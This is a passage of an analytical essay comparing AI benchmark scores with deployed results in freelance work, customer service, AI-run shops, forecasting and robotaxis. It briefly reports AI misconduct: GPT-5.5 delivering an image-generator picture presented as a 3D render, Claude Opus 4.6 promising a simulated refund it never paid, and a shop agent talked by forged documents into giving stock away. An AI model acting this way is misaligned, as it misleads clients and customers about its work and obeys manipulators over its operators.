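|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | A model in a harness | One patch per issue | Nobody | 500 resolved issues | Hidden tests |
| METR's merge study | Five models of 2024 and 2025 | No feedback | Patches by people | 95 issues | Four maintainers |
| METR's first trial | Developers with AI tools | AI allowed at random | The same developers without AI | 246 of their own tasks | Time taken |
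| He and colleagues | Developers with Cursor or Claude Code | Ordinary work, with a target | Their earlier output and colleagues | The company's software | Count of pull requests |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers with up to three kinds of AI tool | Ordinary work | Similar developers a year earlier | Mostly public projects | Counts, from code to releases |

Review is less of an obstacle when a project already has a good way to check the result. One deployed success of this kind is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. In any port, the engineer supplies a working program that shows what the new version should do, and can run the same tests on both. This gives far more guidance than a SWE-bench issue. The engineer also decides that the port is worth doing and when it is safe to release, so a successful port is only weak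 evidence that AI could have designed the program.

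## Office and freelance work: graded samples against finished jobs

The engineers who ported Bun to Rust could run the same tests on the old and new programs. A floor plan or an insurance report can't be checked that way, so a person has to judge whether it is good enough. Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, therefore rely on human judges. In the first results, the best AI model on GDPval matched or beat experienced professionals almost half the time. The best AI agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about six of 240 freelance projects.

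### Tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from a team at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The team chose occupations that pay a lot in total wages and that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote in Excel. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, but half take four hours or less.

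OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and based its results on them. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranks them. Each comparison takes over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original tests, at 47.6%. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

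Scores then rose quickly. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) gives a top score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 that spring. Ties count in the AI's favor, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%, but GPT-5.2 Pro won more than twice as often as it lost.

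Work that loses a comparison on GDPval may still be useful. When other experts looked at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. About 3% were catastrophic, a category for work that could do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis.

An employer has to find those cases, and checking takes time. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the professional would need alone and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

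*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Patwardhan and colleagues put the time a professional needs to do a task (*H*) at 404 minutes and the time to review a model's attempt (*R*) at 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per attempt, so trying it first saves the professional time if more than roughly 28% of its attempts are good enough to use (*w*). At GPT-5's rate of 39%, the professional would work 1.12 times as fast, even though the model alone was 90 times as fast. Using GPT-4o would have taken longer than doing the task without it, because its rate was only 12.5%. This calculation ignores catastrophic mistakes, which could outweigh such a small saving.

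### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from finished jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After filtering the samples and adding a few projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, each with a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and web games.

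Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable, and the majority decides. To pass, the work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's did, and be something a reasonable client would accept as the commissioned work. Evaluators overlook small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
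|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Mostly completed freelance jobs |
| Human time, mean | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Human time, median | 4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Best result in the original paper | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later result, 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

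The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The audits are more convincing. Mazeika and colleagues checked every deliverable that the evaluators had approved, and two of the researchers regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

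The newest results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the increase to July and gives the top score as 16.1%. That was an early figure based on 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

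The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better harnesses and higher spending as well as better models. The first computer-use agents had a default limit of one hour per project, and no agent could spend more than $30. By 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized their work until they fixed it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the others, because it costs more to run.

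### Why one model can score so differently

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings can't explain most of that gap, since GPT-5.5 later scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar success rules: both compare the AI's work with a professional's and count ties as successes. GDPval's rule can be harsher, since a usable document fails if the grader prefers the human version. The longer projects on the Remote Labor Index don't explain much of the difference in results. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe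 music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

The kind of output required matters much more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the output is usually an Office file. The Remote Labor Index concentrates on work that evaluators can see or hear, such as video and 3D models, where current AI is weaker. It also excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. A company that mainly hires freelancers to write marketing copy should therefore expect a much higher success rate than 15.8%.

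GDPval favors AI by leaving out tasks that require proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Its instructions also include everything the model needs. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index also supplies complete briefs, and neither test lets an AI ask the client a question or respond to feedback. These rules could hurt AI as well as help it, because many jobs are harder when you can't ask what the boss wants.

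*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary office work. Models were given tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and had to gather the context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average, but a report can earn about that share and still not be ready to publish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

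### An apartment in at least 25 files

In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted three designs for a bathroom, six furniture layouts for the whole apartment, and technical drawings for the contractor. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The professional reported spending 22 hours on the project.

The brief calls for at least nine rendered images, three boards showing materials, six layout plans, a combined drawing file, four technical plans and a clean copy of the original floor plan in two formats. That makes 25 files, before counting the 3D models and pictures of the wall finishes. The typical GDPval task requires one. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of getting each file right, its chance of getting all 25 right would be

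0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

It could therefore be very good at producing single documents and still fail most projects like this one.

In the first round of tests, evaluators found missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% of the AI deliverables and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. The agent can also misread the instructions. The floor plan is in meters, but the client wanted the furniture dimensions in feet and inches, so an otherwise accurate drawing in meters would not meet the brief.

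GPT-5.5's failure was harder to notice. Its picture of the new bathroom looked good, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client might approve the picture and discover the problem only when someone used the 3D model to view the room from another angle.

Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept its work on this project as finished. Fable 5's ring design and tree-care advertisement also fell short. The ring looked convincing at first, but closer inspection showed problems with the prongs that held the stone.

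Errors of this kind also mislead AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built a judge calibrated on earlier models, but it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25%. To catch the faked bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and agents are still poor at using that kind of software. Brand and Burnham note that Artificial Analysis also used an AI judge for its version of GDPval, so its ratings are better suited to comparing models than to showing how much of their work would satisfy an employer.

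An AI that rarely succeeds can still be useful if its failures are cheap and easy to spot. Clients paid an average of $633 for these projects, so a 15.8% chance of success is worth about $100. That would not cover Fable 5's costs if it used its full $150 budget, but an attempt that cost $20 might be worthwhile. An attempt is worth less if the AI mostly succeeds on cheap projects. In the first tests, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

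### Klarna's 700 agents

No customer is waiting for the work in these benchmarks. Companies that deploy AI see how it affects their customers, but they choose which results to publish. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. A company can attribute a job cut to AI without showing that AI does the job. Two earlier cases show what can happen after such cuts.

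In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its customer service assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents after one month. It had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

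All of these figures came from Klarna, and no outsider appears to have checked them. The figure of 700 is at least arithmetically plausible. It implies that each human agent would have handled about 3,300 chats a month, or roughly 150 per working day, which is manageable if most chats were short and several were open at once. This suggests that the assistant mainly handled simple requests, so the remaining third of the chats may have involved much more than a third of the work.

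In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely with flexible hours so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using its AI assistant, although headlines described the change as a reversal. In November 2025, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

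Klarna's own count supported its claim about volume, but its claim that the service was just as good did not hold up. Average satisfaction could have been equal even if the assistant handled difficult cases badly, because easy ones were much more common. A better test would have randomly assigned similar requests to the assistant and to human agents, then counted how many customers had to contact Klarna again.

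### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

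The bank reversed the cuts in August, before the tribunal decided the case. It admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized to the staff and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving.

The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. If 45 people each work 38 hours a week, they work 1,710 hours between them. For 2,000 calls to fill that time, each call would have to take

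1,710 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.86 hours

or about 51 minutes. Breaks and paperwork would bring the figure down, but it would still be a very long average for a bank's customer service line. The bank may have had other reasons to expect less work, but the calls it said the bot had saved were not enough to explain 45 jobs.

The public record doesn't show how well the bot handled the calls it answered. It may have worked as intended while total calls grew for another reason. The union's evidence was useful because it was about the work left for people, which determines how many staff a bank needs.

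Independently checked results from 2026 office deployments are hard to find, perhaps partly because companies have little reason to publish their failures. The port of Bun is better supported than either customer service claim. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings don't suggest that AI is simply replacing freelancers, though both companies profit when clients buy AI-related work.

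### AI shopkeepers

Running a small business is a clear test because profit or loss can be measured. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking.

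The business had about $1,000 at the start and under $800 at the end. Claude turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15. It bought metal cubes after employees asked for them as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. It gave a discount to anyone who argued for one. It once claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run an office vending business.

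Later in 2025, Anthropic tried again with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It gave the shopkeeper better records of customers and stock, and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent acted as its manager. The shop expanded to other offices and mostly stopped having money-losing weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the tools and procedures, and found the AI manager less useful because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

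Claude did much worse with customers determined to exploit it. When The Wall Street Journal installed a version of the vending machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded Claude to make everything free, and it gave away a PlayStation. They used forged company documents to overrule the AI manager. The machine lost more than $1,000 within a few weeks.

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired staff and ordered supplies, while human baristas made the coffee. According to the Associated Press, the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending went on one-time setup costs, so this doesn't show that the café will lose money in the long run. But the agent also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a very small café.

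Newer models have improved more clearly in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. Opus 4.6 did this partly by promising a refund that it never paid, which would be costly in a business with real customers.

| Claim or test | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
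|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Models with basic tools | Full instructions, one attempt | Experienced professionals | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | Professionals, mostly blind |
| Remote Labor Index | Agents with professional software | Full brief, no questions | The freelancer's own work | 240 projects | Three evaluators |
| Klarna | Assistant built with OpenAI | Live chats, people as backup | Klarna's human agents | Two-thirds of chats | Klarna |
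| Commonwealth Bank | Voice bot | Live calls | Earlier call volume | Customer calls | The bank, challenged by the union |
| Anthropic's first shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Real money, people restocking | Nobody | Running a small shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs |

### When poor integration is to blame

Defenders of AI often blame failed deployments on poor integration, meaning the company gave a capable system the wrong tools, instructions or role. GDPval provides some support for this. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and OpenAI eliminated them by telling the model to check its files carefully. The same changes to its instructions raised its score by five percentage points. Anthropic's shop also improved after it got better records and procedures, but the model had also changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

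The objection fits Klarna only partly. Klarna chose to emphasize cost and could have made it easier to reach a person from the start. But if customers needed people for harder problems, better integration would mean sending those problems to people because the assistant could not do the whole job.

Commonwealth Bank wrongly forecast how many staff it would need. Better software connections would not have helped if managers had misjudged how many calls would remain, and the case provides very little evidence of whether the bot was capable.

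The failures in the newsroom shop and the apartment project are the hardest to blame on integration. The shopkeeper had the tools it needed, but people talked it into giving away the stock. GPT-5.5 had the measurements, 3D software and up to 24 hours, but it delivered a generated picture instead of the render the client had ordered. A stricter checking procedure might have caught both errors, but only if someone had known what to check for.

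## Forecasting: claims that AI predicts as well as the best people

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, so they don't need professional graders as an AI's office documents do. But a forecasting test can still be flawed. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety claimed to have built a superhuman forecasting bot, and other researchers quickly found that its test could not support the claim. By late 2026, AI systems had come close to professional forecasters in much better tests.

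### The superhuman bot of 2024

The political forecaster Nate Silver said on a podcast that AI would need 15 or 20 years to forecast at a superhuman level. Phan, Zeng and colleagues responded in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) by announcing FiveThirtyNine, "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users could type in any question and get a probability, such as the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. According to The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*, the bot searched the internet, and the model followed a detailed prompt to analyze the results and judge how likely "yes" and "no" were.

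Phan and colleagues compared the bot with the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus and said it beat experienced individuals and roughly matched crowds of them. A crowd's combined forecast usually beats most of its members because their errors partly cancel. *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, left "superhuman" out of the announcement but argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches them is superhuman in a similar sense. Anyone who read only the original title would probably have thought the bot could beat the best people.

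Within days, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, argued that this and three other papers had misled the public about how well AI could forecast. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, because much of its own work would be obsolete if a simple program built around a language model could forecast that well. Scott Alexander described some of the bot's errors in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). When asked whether Joe Biden would be president the next year, the bot seemed to treat this as a question about his age and mental state, although he had already dropped out of the election.

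A few strange answers can't refute an average over many questions. The more serious objection was to how Phan and colleagues obtained that average.

### How a back-test leaks answers

They used a back-test, so the answers were already known when they ran it. They chose questions that had resolved after GPT-4o's main training data ended, and set the search engine to return only articles from before a cutoff date. A back-test gives results in days instead of months, but the answers can still reach the bot.

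Search results are one way that information from after the cutoff date can reach a forecasting system. If a news site publishes an article in 2022 and updates it in 2024, a search engine may list it under the earlier date. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with the cutoff set to October 1, 2023, and gave the first result as an example of the date filter failing.

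The answer may also have been in the model's training data. Developers' stated cutoff dates are often estimates based on the main training data, and later rounds of training can add newer information. A model trained on reports of an election result can't reliably exclude that result from its forecast.

The choice of questions can leak answers even if the model and the search engine have no information from after the forecast date. Suppose researchers collect 100 questions about whether particular leaders will leave office by 2030. After a year, 20 leaders have left, and their questions have resolved as "yes". The other 80 leaders are still in office, so their questions remain open and a back-test leaves them out. A bot that gives "yes" a 99% chance every time would score almost perfectly on that back-test.

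Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of leakage make language models' results on forecasting tests hard to trust, and that it is hard to infer real-world forecasting ability from a test score.

In a live test, forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so an AI can't find it through a search or have learned it in training. If the organizers fix the questions and deadlines in advance, they also can't select the questions that happened to resolve early. However, live tests are slow, and a bot can still copy human forecasts it finds online unless the organizers hide them.

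Back-tests are still useful for building a system. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that forecasting companies can rerun a past question with different instructions as often as they like, which people can't do once they know the answer.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

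(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster does worse. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On 177 past Metaculus questions, the forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine had an average score of 0.0934 and the crowd had 0.0952, where lower is better. Before its developers applied a formula that corrects for overconfidence or excessive caution, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. They didn't apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

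The bot's lead was also tiny, at 0.0018 per question, or about 0.32 points over all 177 questions. If a leaked article had raised the bot's forecast from 40% to 98% for an event that happened, its score on that question would have improved from 0.36 to almost zero, so one leaked answer could account for the whole lead.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 1,499 questions about late 2025. These questions were probably harder than FiveThirtyNine's, because Gemini 3 Pro scored worse despite being a much stronger model than GPT-4o, which FiveThirtyNine uses.

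Luck is a problem even when everyone answers the same questions. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to distinguish a correct forecast of 70% from a mistaken one of 60%. If each event really has a 70% chance, the better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 points per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.092. For the advantage to be twice its standard error, the number of independent questions must be about

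(2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

Metaculus compares bots and people with a head-to-head score, using only questions that both answered. For a yes-or-no question, it is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the probability the bot gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability the humans gave it. Zero means they did equally well. If the bot said 60% and the humans said 80%, the bot scores −29 if the event happens and +69 if it doesn't.

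Confident mistakes lose many points under this kind of scoring. In 2024, one bot lost 383 points against other bots on a single question about a music award because it gave the actual outcome a 1% chance. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the head-to-head comparison with them. At that stage, the bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with professionals. Metaculus attributed such differences to noise.

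### Bots against professionals

Metaculus started a live tournament in July 2024, two months before the Center for AI Safety's announcement. Metaculus pays ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, to answer about 100 of the questions in each comparison. The Pros work in a private project, so the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus also writes many questions that don't appear elsewhere. In the first tournament, bots had 24 hours to answer each question, and only their last forecast counted.

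The first tournament also gave related questions less weight. If Metaculus asks whether mpox will reach each of 15 countries, one large outbreak could settle most of the questions the same way. Counting them as 15 separate tests would make the results look more certain than they are.

The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions the Pros hadn't answered, so a bot couldn't join the team by getting lucky on the questions the Pros also answered. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the teams. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the gaps between the teams up to that point, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the newest gap, published on December 1.

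| Period | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. The series has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025, when much of the improvement must have happened.

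If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 would mean they gave it about 79%. In summer 2026 the average difference was almost zero, but the interval is wide enough that either team could be several points better. Judging by the spread of the spring scores, Metaculus would need more than 800 shared questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero.

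An average near zero can also hide differences between the teams. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead by 3.5 points on numeric questions, but behind by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions. There were only 21 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences may not hold with more questions.

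Individual Pros have done better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The team scores also depend on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots finished 12 points behind the Pros.

These bots do more than ask a model like ChatGPT for a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, uses several AI research services, examines the web pages that will settle a question, and combines repeated forecasts, according to its maker. Metaculus also enters standard models with a simple prompt and a news search. At least one of these standard models had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026, and Metaculus found only one in the top 20.

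In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for standard models with a standard prompt. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put such models about six months behind the specialized systems, so the near tie in spring doesn't show that the projection was too cautious.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

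The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It generates others automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. These generated questions favor AI because a model can quickly look up past values and calculate how often something has happened.

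In July 2026, shortly after Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said that AI had reached superforecaster level, the institute reported that several systems had probably done so. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above that median on the automatically generated questions.

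The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and superforecasters. The data therefore could not distinguish the two, which is weaker than showing that they were equally accurate. The institute also hadn't collected superforecasters' predictions since 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on questions they never saw.

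Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters, considers it a fundamental flaw that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Warren Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation of this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He wants both to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same access to information. He also objects to treating Metaculus's Pros as superforecasters, because his company certifies its own forecasters and combines their forecasts in trained teams.

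Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. In its example, superforecasters correctly kept their forecasts steady when the Federal Reserve had given no real signal. The company would lose business if clients decided that cheap AI forecasts were just as good, but its objection about the questions is sound. It also cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments, which they had in the 2024 and 2025 results but not in those from 2026.

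The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The round could answer Hatch's main objection if current AI systems forecast the same questions under the same conditions. Good Judgment worries that the round will only give the institute newer human forecasts to extrapolate from.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Cup had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers.

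The human competitors entered a public contest with a $5,000 prize pool and were not a selected team of professionals. Hindustan Times notes that they weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Some were probably very good, but the result doesn't show that AI can beat the Pros or Good Judgment's teams.

The Cup also rewards persistence, because entrants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. A bot that checks the news every day therefore has an advantage over a person with less time. Constant updates are useful to some customers, but providing them is different from making a better forecast at a given moment, which the bot tournaments measure. Metaculus has also revealed the crowd's combined forecast partway through Cup questions, so later forecasters could copy it.

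Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He credits their speed, since an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system once read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

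Jeffrey Liang, who made the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win could mean that a bot's performance now depends mostly on the underlying models, or that a single contest involves a lot of luck.

Some developers have also bet real money, which is closer to deployed performance. FutureSearch's AI had increased a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by 6% since June, and one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result is among the best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user could earn. Bots that lost money also get much less publicity.

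| Claim or test | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, 2024 | GPT-4o with web search | Back-test with a date filter | Metaculus crowd | 177 resolved questions | Known outcomes |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Team of ten top bots | Live, human forecasts hidden | Team of ten Pros | 99 shared questions | Later events |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Specialized AI systems | Live for AI, human forecasts from 2024 | Superforecasters | Different questions, adjusted statistically | Later events |
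| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individual bots | Live, with updates | Members of the public who entered | Questions lasting up to four months | Later events |

### Which people AI now matches

There is good evidence that the best specialized systems can match or beat strong amateurs on questions that resolve within a few months. They have probably also caught up with the Metaculus crowd. A selected team of ten top bots is nearly level with the Pros, whom Metaculus uses as a tougher standard than its general community. But that result is for a team rather than a single product, and some individual Pros still beat every bot in summer 2026.

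It is plausible that AI predicts as well as the best professionals on short-term questions, but this is not yet established. The Metaculus team results do not support the claim that AI is clearly better. Good Judgment says language models haven't equaled its superforecasters in client work, but concedes that the sample is small.

Parity may not extend to other kinds of questions. Some questions are conditional, such as how crime would change if a new law passed. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI did significantly worse on these, and experts told Alexander in 2026 that it was probably still behind top superforecasters. Forecasts over several years are largely untested because competent AI forecasters are too new. Both people and AI have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium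 Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. This is a reason to be cautious about human forecasts of AGI too.

An AI forecaster can be useful without matching the best people. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company with hundreds of small decisions to make may get better value from the AI forecasts, even if they are slightly less accurate.

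Critics of the 2024 claim showed that one back-test of a GPT-4o bot was unreliable. That is not evidence against these newer results, which come from stronger systems that answered live questions two years later. The newer results also do not show that Phan and colleagues were right in 2024, when the best bots in Metaculus's live tournament finished 11 points behind the Pros. Metaculus wrote at the time that Silver's skepticism was still warranted. It was right about the systems of 2024, but its own tournaments now suggest that his estimate of 15 or 20 years was much too long.

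## Driving: robotaxis compared with human drivers on the road

Nate Silver expected AI to take much longer to match good forecasters than it did, whereas Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has expected self-driving cars too soon. He has been predicting them since at least 2013, often with dates, so anyone can check his predictions against the cars on the road. Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have also now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

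### Tesla's deadlines

In 2016, Musk said all new Teslas had the hardware for full self-driving. He set his best-known deadlines in April 2019. In 2025, he told investors that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half of the US population by the end of that year, according to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*.

| Promise by Musk or Tesla | Deadline | What was on the road by then |
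|---|---|---|
| April 2019: a million robotaxis, with no need for driver oversight | 2020 | No robotaxis; a few owners were trying software that they had to supervise |
| 2025: service for half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin, with a safety monitor in each car, and the San Francisco Bay Area, with human drivers |
| January 2026: seven more cities | End of June 2026 | Two of the seven, Dallas and Houston |

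Tesla missed its latest deadline, in June, by much less than its first. It started service in Miami, Orlando and Tampa within three weeks of that deadline, but had still not started in Phoenix or Las Vegas by November.

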